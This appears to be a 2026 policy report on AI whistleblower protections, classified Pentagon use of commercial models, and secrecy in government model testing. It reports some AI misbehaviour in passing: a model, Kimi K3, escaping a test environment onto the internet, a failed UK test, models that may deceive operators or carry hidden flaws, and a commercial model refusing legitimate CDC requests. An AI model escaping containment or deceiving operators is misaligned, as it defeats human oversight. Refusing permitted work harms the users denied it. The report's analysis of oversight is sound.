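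According to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026), Trump has fired nearly 20 inspectors general in his second term, and his administration put a hold on funding for the council that coordinates their work. Most of the dismissals came in January 2025 and included the Defense Department's inspector general, who takes complaints from the National Security Agency. A federal judge later ruled that Trump had broken the law by not giving Congress proper notice, but declined to reinstate the inspectors. An inspector general who sides with a whistleblower against a favored AI project would have reason to fear being fired.

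### Nira Schwartz and the missile-defense tests

Nira Schwartz's dispute with the defense contractor TRW is probably closer to the engineer's problem, because it was about a technical judgment. Schwartz joined TRW in 1995 and worked on software meant to help a missile interceptor distinguish warheads from decoys. She concluded that the software did not work as well as the company claimed. TRW fired her in 1996, and she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens bring fraud cases on the government's behalf.

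The Pentagon asked a team of scientists from federally funded laboratories to review the software. The team said it was well designed and worked properly, though it depended on good advance knowledge of the targets. But GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in 2002 that the team had not processed the raw data from a 1997 flight test, so its review could neither prove nor disprove TRW's claim. GAO also found that the contractors had told the government about the test's main limitations in the months after the flight.

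In the lawsuit, the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep sensitive evidence out of court, and the case ended without a trial on whether the software worked. Schwartz may have been wrong about fraud or about parts of the engineering. Only a congressional audit established that the official review could not have shown who was right. A dispute about a secret AI model's motives would be even harder to resolve, because researchers have no agreed test for them.

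### Laws for unclassified AI work

In some places, other laws can protect engineers who work only on unclassified models. California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, bars large AI developers from punishing certain employees who tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with power to act about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, and employees who suffer retaliation can sue.

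California's AI law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). A programmer without those duties who finds a problem may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers violations of law.

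SB 53 might not last in its present form. Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to identify and challenge state AI laws, as Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) describe in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would replace state frontier safety laws with federal rules. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the bill's sponsor hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

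The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people, including former employees and independent contractors. It would also protect people who report that a company failed to respond to a specific danger to public safety, even if the company broke no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, a member of Congress will have to reintroduce it.

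In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects contractors as well as employees and generally requires the employer to prove that a dismissal was not retaliation. It also protects some public disclosures, for example when there is an imminent danger. But the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, and the AI Act exempts systems used solely for military, defense or national security purposes, so a European engineer working on a secret military model would get little help from either law.

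### The UK Official Secrets Act

Under Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989, members of the intelligence services commit a crime if they disclose anything about their work without permission, even if the disclosure does no harm. Other civil servants and government contractors commit a crime only if the disclosure is damaging and concerns a listed subject, such as defense. UK AISI's staff would normally be in the second group.

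Under the 1989 Act, a person cannot avoid conviction by arguing that the disclosure served the public interest. The House of Lords confirmed this for intelligence officers in 2002, in the case of David Shayler, a former MI5 officer who had given documents to a newspaper. The judges noted that Shayler could have asked for permission to disclose the information and challenged a refusal in court. An American engineer waiting for security instructions has no equivalent right under the 1998 Act. In 2020, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended a public interest defense and an independent commissioner to investigate concerns. The National Security Act 2023 added neither and left the 1989 Act in place.

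### What AI staff and companies disclosed in 2026

The public learned of the most serious AI incidents of July 2026 from the companies' own announcements rather than from individual whistleblowers. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts these announcements. OpenAI's staff also helped the outside investigators explain the attack on Hugging Face.

If the models behind that attack had belonged to a classified project, Hugging Face could still have announced the break-in but might never have learned who did it. The project's staff could have discussed the attack only with cleared investigators, and officials could have classified the transcripts.

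AI staff also signed open letters, including "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Classification would have restricted these letters less, because people can argue about the pace of AI development without revealing secrets. But signers with clearances might have had to submit a draft for government review and leave out their best evidence.

Staff without clearances take risks too. In 2024, Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026, it fired a safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove such a firing was retaliation.

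Neither dispute depended on government secrets, so classification would not have kept either from becoming public. But government officials can often forbid the kind of argument in the press that can embarrass a company into changing its policy.

### The case for restricting disclosure

A well-meaning whistleblower can do damage. An engineer who publishes logs to prove that a model deceives its operators may also reveal what the model can do, which systems it runs on and how to make it misbehave. Nobody can take the logs back if she has misread them. She may know only one compartment of the project and not know that another team has already dealt with the problem. A confidential channel lets someone with wider access check her claim before anything is published.

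Such channels have sometimes worked. Segrè raised his alarm about Oak Ridge through Los Alamos's leadership, and the Army changed its practice without the public learning anything. According to Fox's letter, an inspector general hand-delivered another unusually sensitive complaint to Congress in 2020, and Fox knew of only two urgent-concern complaints that had needed such treatment. Most complaints should therefore be easier to deliver than the one that took eight months.

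Congress could keep the confidential channel but leave fewer opportunities for delay. It could set a deadline for security instructions and let the engineer go to the committees' secure rooms if the deadline passes. It could also give inspectors general a few cleared AI specialists who do not work for the project. Neither change would require her to reveal secrets outside the government.

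## Frontier models on classified networks and how they are tested

The engineer in that example is invented, but commercial AI models do run on American classified networks. The Pentagon has named the companies that supply the models but has published far less about how it tests them.

### From an isolated GPT-4 to Claude Gov

Microsoft told Bloomberg in May 2024 that it had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 on an air-gapped cloud for American intelligence agencies, after 18 months of work. The model could read users' files but could not learn from them, which helped keep one user's secrets out of another user's answers. The agencies still had to test and accredit it.

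Intelligence and defense agencies also began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025, the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of Claude versions for national security customers. Claude reached classified users mostly through Maven, a military data system made by the software company Palantir. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that the military used Claude during the Iran conflict and in an operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses, according to The Free Press Journal.

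In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes. The prototypes became the basis of the tools now on classified networks, as Biddle reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

The Pentagon's best-known AI platform, GenAI.mil, is unclassified. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are approved for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) calls semi-official, covers top secret data.

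### Suppliers in late 2026

The eight companies that signed agreements in May 2026 are to provide AI at both classified levels. It was unclear then how many were authorized to do so, and Pentagon spokespeople did not answer when DefenseScoop asked (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026). Some of the companies were still negotiating their contracts.

On September 10, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved from Claude to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Maven's users already had ChatGPT and Grok.

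| Supplier | Publicly known classified use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT had no top secret clearance in February 2026; Maven's users had it by September |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Maven's users had Grok by September |
| Google | Signed for both levels; Gemini's use on GenAI.mil is unclassified |
| Nvidia | Signed for both levels; offers open models, which the Pentagon can inspect and modify |
| Reflection AI | Signed for both levels before it had released a model |
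| Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | Signed for both levels; also supply cloud computing |
| Anthropic | In use since 2024; the Pentagon had moved most work to other models by September |

### The dispute over terms of use

Anthropic lost its place because it and the Pentagon disagreed about what the military could do with Claude. In fall 2025, the Pentagon told the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

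Amodei based both partly on Anthropic's training and testing of the model. He thought that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also made a political rather than technical argument, that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

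Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable at a meeting on February 24, 2026, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the military. It is reasonable for elected officials and their appointees, rather than a company, to decide how the country fights. But under the Pentagon's terms, a developer whose tests show that a model is unfit for some lawful use can only advise against that use.

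On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label DefenseScoop describes as typically reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on August 27, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The government had first argued that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude on military systems, but it dropped this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

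The appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the law behind it as not requiring hostile intent. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. It also relied on Anthropic's power to influence Claude through training and possible updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

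OpenAI, Google and xAI also train their models and could supply a flawed update, so the majority's worry applies to the replacements too. Testing each version before use would help, although ordinary tests would probably miss a deliberately hidden flaw. The dispute may make other suppliers more reluctant to say publicly that their models are unfit for a military use.

### The path to a classified network

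#### Adaptation

A supplier first adapts its commercial model for government use, because the model may refuse work that government staff have good reason to do. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. The public version's refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to the military version's.

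In a contract document released to The Intercept, the Pentagon asks OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. OpenAI may well be right, but it has not published the full contract.

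#### Security accreditation

The supplier, or the cloud company that hosts its model, then needs security accreditation. Assessors check things such as who can log in, how the system encrypts and records data, and whether outsiders could break in. A senior official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The supplier's premises may also need a clearance. Anthropic waited 18 months for its Top Secret facility clearance.

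Accreditation mostly establishes whether a system protects its data and stays available, not whether the model behaves as intended. If a model invents the location of an enemy radar, the system still meets its security requirements as long as the false answer reaches only authorized users through an encrypted connection. A system with a very reliable model would fail accreditation if anyone could log in without a password.

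Newer suppliers say the process for joining secret and top secret networks now takes less than three months, down from 18 months or longer, according to a Reuters report carried in Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. The Pentagon may have cut duplicate paperwork, or it may be examining suppliers less closely, and the companies' figure does not show which.

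#### Acceptance tests

The Pentagon can test a model before deploying it, according to an Anthropic court filing described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). A good acceptance test would use the adapted version of the model, with the same data and tools it would have in real operations. It would measure how often the model makes mistakes, exceeds its instructions, misreports its actions or refuses requests.

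#### Operation and updates

Once the model is running, the supplier may be unable to monitor its use. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the scoring system cannot intervene. Anthropic's usage policy was only a contractual promise, and the company had no technical means of enforcing it.

Anthropic can update Claude only with the approval of the government and the cloud provider, according to AI News (2026), citing WIRED. This lets officials keep a version they have tested instead of accepting an untested update. But a flawed version could remain in use after Anthropic has fixed the public one.

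### Who does the testing

#### The operational test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to give lawmakers and the defense secretary independent judgments of new weapons. Military test agencies usually conduct the trials. The office approves the test plans for programs it oversees and reports on the results. In December 2024, the Pentagon issued a manual on testing AI-enabled systems that fall under the office's oversight.

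In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to about 45 and end its contractor support. He said this would remove redundant work and save more than $300 million a year. Even at full size, the office might have had little to do with ChatGPT on Maven, because it mainly oversees major programs, and a software service or prototype can fall outside its oversight. The cuts make the office less likely to oversee more of these services and prototypes.

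#### The digital and AI office

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes testing guidance and buys the models. It has sometimes worked with outsiders, including the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, which helped run a trial that the office described in January 2025. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts looked for flaws in three language models that the military might use in medicine, and they reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

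In August 2025, the Pentagon placed CDAO under Michael, who later negotiated with Anthropic and now oversees the change of suppliers. An official in his position has an interest in deploying models quickly, so CDAO is not a fully independent judge of whether they are ready.

#### The NSA and Cyber Command

In May 2026, General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and Cyber Command, set up a task force to bring commercial models onto the two agencies' most secret networks. Politico learned of it from three people familiar with the effort, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. A Cyber Command officer leads the task force, and the NSA's AI Security Center supplies most of the technical expertise.

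New models that find software vulnerabilities faster than the best human hackers prompted the effort. Charles Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, said the task force is necessary because both attackers and defenders will need these tools. Its members probably understand the threats to their networks better than any outside reviewer. But the task force has to both speed up deployment and judge whether it is safe, and those aims will sometimes conflict.

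#### The suppliers

Developers do much of the behavioral testing before a model reaches the government. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the models had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. But Anthropic cannot easily test how a model behaves with secret data and military tools that the company is not allowed to see. Government testing under Executive Order 14409 is a separate process.

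### Required tests and waivers

No single rule requires every model on a classified network to pass a behavioral test. The requirements depend on what the model is part of.

| Check | When it applies | Who can relax it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security accreditation | Before a system handles classified data | The authorizing official, by accepting the remaining risk | Sometimes the approved level |
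| Operational testing | Major programs and others that the test office oversees | The test office, by not selecting a smaller program for oversight | An annual report, often without the details |
| Review of autonomous weapons | Before the military develops or fields certain weapons | The deputy secretary, for urgent military need | The policy, but rarely the decisions |
| Risk practices of October 2024 | "High-impact" uses of AI in national security | The agency's chief AI officer | The rules |

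In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a framework alongside a national security memorandum. The framework required agencies to test high-impact AI in realistic conditions, assess its risks and monitor it in use. An agency could waive a requirement that would seriously impede its critical operations.

The framework may no longer have much force. Biden's main AI order had called for the memorandum, and in January 2025 Trump told officials to review all policies adopted under that order and to change or withdraw any that conflicted with his own. His June 2026 memo set a new direction for national security AI. An outside reviewer should not assume that an agency follows the 2024 practices unless the agency confirms it.

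Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026 aims to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release and lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles to rapid deployment. It also created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Hegseth argued that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs the danger of imperfect alignment. That argument is easier to defend for a model that summarizes reports than for one that helps choose targets.

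To make testing more consistent, Congress directed the Pentagon in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 to form a team, led by CDAO, to write a common framework for assessing AI models. The framework is not due until June 2027, and several more generations of models will probably have appeared by then.

### What outsiders cannot establish

The Intercept had to sue to obtain more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted. By September 2026, the government had released only one contract for a classified deployment, OpenAI's. Because of the redactions, outsiders cannot tell which tests the suppliers' models must pass or what happens if they fail.

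Outsiders also cannot tell how closely the classified models resemble the public ones. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that in February 2026 the ChatGPT OpenAI offered the military on GenAI.mil was the same one everyone else used, while Google and xAI had removed some restrictions from their models. By August, OpenAI's product on the platform was called ChatGPT Mil. These details about GenAI.mil do not establish how the version on Maven behaves.

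It is also unclear how much other developers can monitor. When OpenAI announced its classified agreement in February 2026, it said it would keep control of its safety systems and involve its own cleared staff. This would give it more oversight than Anthropic had, but outsiders cannot check whether the arrangement works in practice.

Michael's main argument for using several suppliers is that depending on one would leave the military with an inferior model if that company fell behind. Using several also has a safety benefit. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that users can compare the models' answers and learn that the systems work differently. She added that users need training so they do not delegate too much to the machines. Comparing answers would not reveal an error that all the models share.

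Officials also have good reason to keep suppliers from reading military prompts, which may contain battle plans. But Anthropic could not have searched the Pentagon's records for misbehavior the way it searched its own. Unless the developer's cleared staff can read those records, government staff would have to recognize a problem that the developer may already have seen elsewhere.

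## Government testing of new models and what is published

The Pentagon tests models it intends to use. CAISI also tests commercial models the government may never buy, often before the public can use them, and it used to publish some of its findings. In 2026 the White House shifted much of this work toward the intelligence agencies, and CAISI published less.

### CAISI's testing agreements

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. It already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

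Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, and experts from other agencies could join the tests. The agreements also allowed testing in classified environments, which is useful because testers need secret information to check whether a model gives correct advice on building a nuclear weapon. But the results of such a test will normally be secret too.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that CAISI's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency. CAISI published some assessments anyway, but apparently for only a few of the models it tested, and mostly for Chinese ones that anyone could download. In November 2025, for example, it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on hacking, programming, science and mathematics.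 It judged the model the best from any Chinese developer at the time, but behind the leading American ones. Even before the White House intervened, the public could read little about CAISI's tests of unreleased American models.

### What Executive Order 14409 makes secret

In May, spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test new models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026). Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reports that Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking, and that he also wanted a role for Commerce.

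Section 3 of President Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of testing models for hacking ability. They must consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, and several White House officials. They had 60 days to create a classified benchmark, a standard set of scored tests, and to design a voluntary program for developers.

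| Part of section 3 | What the order provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A classified process for assessing hacking ability | Whether officials may publish any scores |
| Covered frontier models | The NSA director decides which models pass the threshold | Whether the public learns which models they are |
| Sharing of assessments | Officials may share them with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Who decides, and on what grounds |
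| Government access | Developers may offer up to 30 days | What else the testers may look for |
| Trusted partners | Developers and officials jointly choose who gets early access | The criteria for choosing them |

The sharing provision is the only one in section 3 that might help outside researchers. Officials could use it to give a university scientist a detailed account of a model's weaknesses, or they could choose never to use it. They would have to prepare an unclassified version for a scientist without a clearance.

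The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, rather than to the public. The government may therefore have a model for more than a month before ordinary users get it. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer that offered two days would still comply with the order. Government access also comes with nondisclosure requirements that protect the developer's intellectual property, so testers may have to withhold even unclassified findings.

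Participation is voluntary, but developers apparently cannot refuse the label. Breaking Defense reports that Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that the NSA decides with a benchmark "you can't see or contest". On a plain reading he is right, because the director's decision does not depend on the developer's consent and the order gives nobody a right to challenge it in court. The label has no direct legal effect, since section 3 authorizes no mandatory license or approval, but the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that the voluntary program could become something companies feel obliged to join.

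#### Hacking ability and misalignment

The benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so whether a model counts as a covered frontier model depends on how well it can hack, regardless of whether it deceives its operators or follows instructions.

Testers may notice misalignment while they measure hacking ability, as UK AISI did in July, but the order does not require them to look for it or report it. Whether they notice it will depend largely on how they score the tests, since a benchmark that recorded only whether a model broke into a system would leave out whatever else the model did during the test.

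Trump's national security memo of June 5 requires agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. This applies to systems that the agencies use themselves, so it would not oblige anyone to check a new commercial model for misalignment before its public release.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

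Within about a week of the order, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while they implemented it. The Wall Street Journal reported this, citing unnamed sources, in an article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who had pushed for security to play a bigger part in testing. CAISI continued to test models internally.

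A short pause would have been reasonable while officials worked out which findings were sensitive. But some officials thought Cairncross and his allies simply wanted more control over testing, and that the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing. The White House had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement. The announcement contained no test results, so its removal is hard to explain as protection of secrets and seems more like an effort to control what the government said about AI.

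CAISI was in a weak position to object. Days after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April, the White House had asked him to resign. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the administration did not explain why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. That month the White House left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a new program for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities.

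Despite the halt, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) in July, on Moonshot AI's latest model. The leading American models produced full exploits (working attacks) in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 produced none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The testers still found that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone gave it initial access. Officials may have allowed the report because it concerned a Chinese model, or because the British were free to publish it anyway.

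### The case for secret tests

Secrecy has some sensible purposes. A foreign intelligence service that knew what was in the benchmark could work out which attacks the American government can and cannot detect. Hickok (2026) accepts this reason in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, although she opposes the order. Developers could also train their models on published questions, which would make the scores useless, and attackers could use a detailed report on how a model's safeguards fail.

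These reasons are strongest for the test questions and for working attacks. They are weaker for a model's overall score, which can be published without revealing the questions. They hardly apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners, which contain no technical secrets.

### Objections in Congress and outside it

Some of the criticism came from the president's own party. On June 26, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible." He argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI.

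Budd also took the order to mean that the NSA director decides when to share assessments with researchers. The text lets the director decide which models are covered, but it does not clearly assign the decision about sharing to anyone. If a senator and the agencies can read this provision differently, a researcher who wants an assessment may not know whom to ask.

In an August 13 letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), Representative Ro Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Trump had told CAISI in his July 2025 AI Action Plan to research this and publish evaluations as appropriate. Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary to explain by September 1 why CAISI had stopped publishing the findings, why the May announcement was removed and why the two directors had left.

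Both letters mainly concern what Americans can learn about Chinese models. Neither asks for a public account of how the most capable American models behave, or for tests of misalignment. Even if the administration did everything Budd and Khanna requested, a secret American project could still be exempt from outside review.

In a June 17 critique, Hickok points out that the order does not require the agencies to give Congress an unclassified summary and gives Congress's audit office no role. By contrast, officials who approve drugs or set vehicle safety rules usually have to publish their criteria and keep records that courts and experts can examine later. Hickok also doubts that foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. That seems right, since many regard it as a foreign spy agency.

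The comparison with drugs has limits. A regulator can publish a drug's toxic dose without making the drug more dangerous, but a published method for making a model hack a power station might be copied the same day. Still, this risk does not justify denying Congress an unclassified summary.

### Federally funded centers as assessors

A more modest proposal would keep the benchmark secret but add a second group of experts. Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a technical error.

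Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centers such as MITRE's national security center, the Institute for Defense Analyses and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory as third-party assessors. The centers would assess the models and cleared officials would make the final decision, much like the process the government already uses to approve commercial cloud services. Separately, NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

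The centers do not depend on money from AI developers, so they would have no financial interest in whether a model gets the label. They do depend on the government, and Liu counts their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage. Those relationships probably are an advantage when the centers check a company's claims, but they are also a reason for caution when the centers check the NSA's own judgment, as the incomplete review of TRW's missile-defense software suggests.

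Liu admits that another assessor would add time and expense. With a maximum of 30 days, the centers would have to work alongside the NSA rather than after it. The plan would improve a secret test and is more likely to succeed than a demand for full publication. It would give the public little new information about the models, although the criteria for trusted partners would be open.

### The NSA and the Super Intelligence Force

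In August, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said his agency wanted access to "all the models", as Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports. He did not name the companies he was talking to or say whether any had supplied an unreleased model. "Access" could mean ordinary use of a company's service, a copy on a government network, or a security test. The order's deadline had passed on August 1, but it was not clear that the voluntary program was fully operating.

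The NSA was already experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to a New York Times report cited by Defense One. This experience should help the agency recognize a dangerous hacking model. But because the NSA can use such models itself, it also has a reason to prefer that they exist and that nobody outside knows exactly what they can do.

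The same month, the White House told developers that it would exclude open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from the program. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the administration wants the world to adopt American open-weight models. The exclusion has little effect on outsiders, who can test an open model once it is released. It could do more harm to the public, because a developer cannot recall an open model if someone finds a danger after release.

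The Super Intelligence Force, under the intelligence director, Jay Clayton, coordinates federal work on AI. Its members include Emil Michael of the Pentagon, who led the move away from Claude, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff and will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as companies. Trump has also commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers.

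CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Two former officials quoted in Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* say the White House has asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the center more attention and money. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, objects that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter for the executive to decide in secret, at the expense of privacy and civil rights.

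The center would already have had little independence from a government laboratory, because both answer to the same president, and this arrangement reduces it further. The auditors in the companies' voluntary accord with the White House may not fill that gap, since the accord covers private companies.

#### Whether the center has resumed publishing

In late October, the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risks of AI models in chemistry, which it had developed through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The Associated Press was therefore slightly too broad when it described the center, as of November 8, as having stopped publishing its research.

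On November 24, the center released draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone with a task such as making a weapon. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives February 22, 2027, as the deadline for public comments.

The center is therefore publishing methods again, which outsiders can criticize and use in their own tests. But it does not seem to have published an assessment of a named American model since the halt, and the methods alone do not show what its testers found.

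### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI has much more money than its American counterpart. The Associated Press puts the American budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British one, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimates that the British budget is almost six times as large. UK AISI also has more than three times the staff.

UK AISI also publishes more. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results from two years of testing. The institute has also published hacking results for two named open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and explained in general terms how it got them. AISI says some of its tests measure single skills at four levels of difficulty, while others require a model to carry out a long attack on a simulated network. These descriptions give readers some idea of what a score means without revealing the tests.

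The institute's report on its own failed test in July is more unusual. A government agency that loses control of a test has a strong incentive to keep quiet, and a classified program could probably have lawfully kept the failure secret.

UK AISI's findings also reach the public through the companies. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported flaws privately that the companies did not mention, so this comparison could understate its work.

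Working closely with intelligence agencies evidently need not prevent a testing institute from publishing. UK AISI publishes a lot while working with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, as the institute's interim director. UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model, however, and it depends on American companies and officials who can withhold one.

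### What outsiders can see in China

In Chinese civilian testing, the pass mark is public but the results are not, which is nearly the reverse of the American benchmark. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published detailed instructions for the assessment. The bank of questions that a model should refuse must contain at least 500, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled from it. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of registered services, but not their scores.

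An outsider can therefore know exactly what a Chinese chatbot had to do to pass, while nobody without access can know this about a covered frontier model in the United States. But the Chinese test mostly covers forbidden content, including political content, so it would be a poor way to find out whether a model deceives its operators or attacks other computers.

The registration rules also do not apply to models that a developer keeps from the public, such as military ones. China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers defense, science and technology, and several other broad fields. The revision added "work secrets", official information that is not a state secret but could do harm if it leaked. Together, the two categories would let officials withhold most findings about a state AI project. China has no counterpart to UK AISI's public incident report.

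Foreign researchers can still examine many Chinese models because the developers release the weights. According to Khanna's letter, a researcher reported in August that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment onto the open internet. The researcher did not need the Chinese government's permission to examine the model. If a model were classified in either country, outsiders would have neither the weights nor the official results.

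## JASON and other cleared outside advisers

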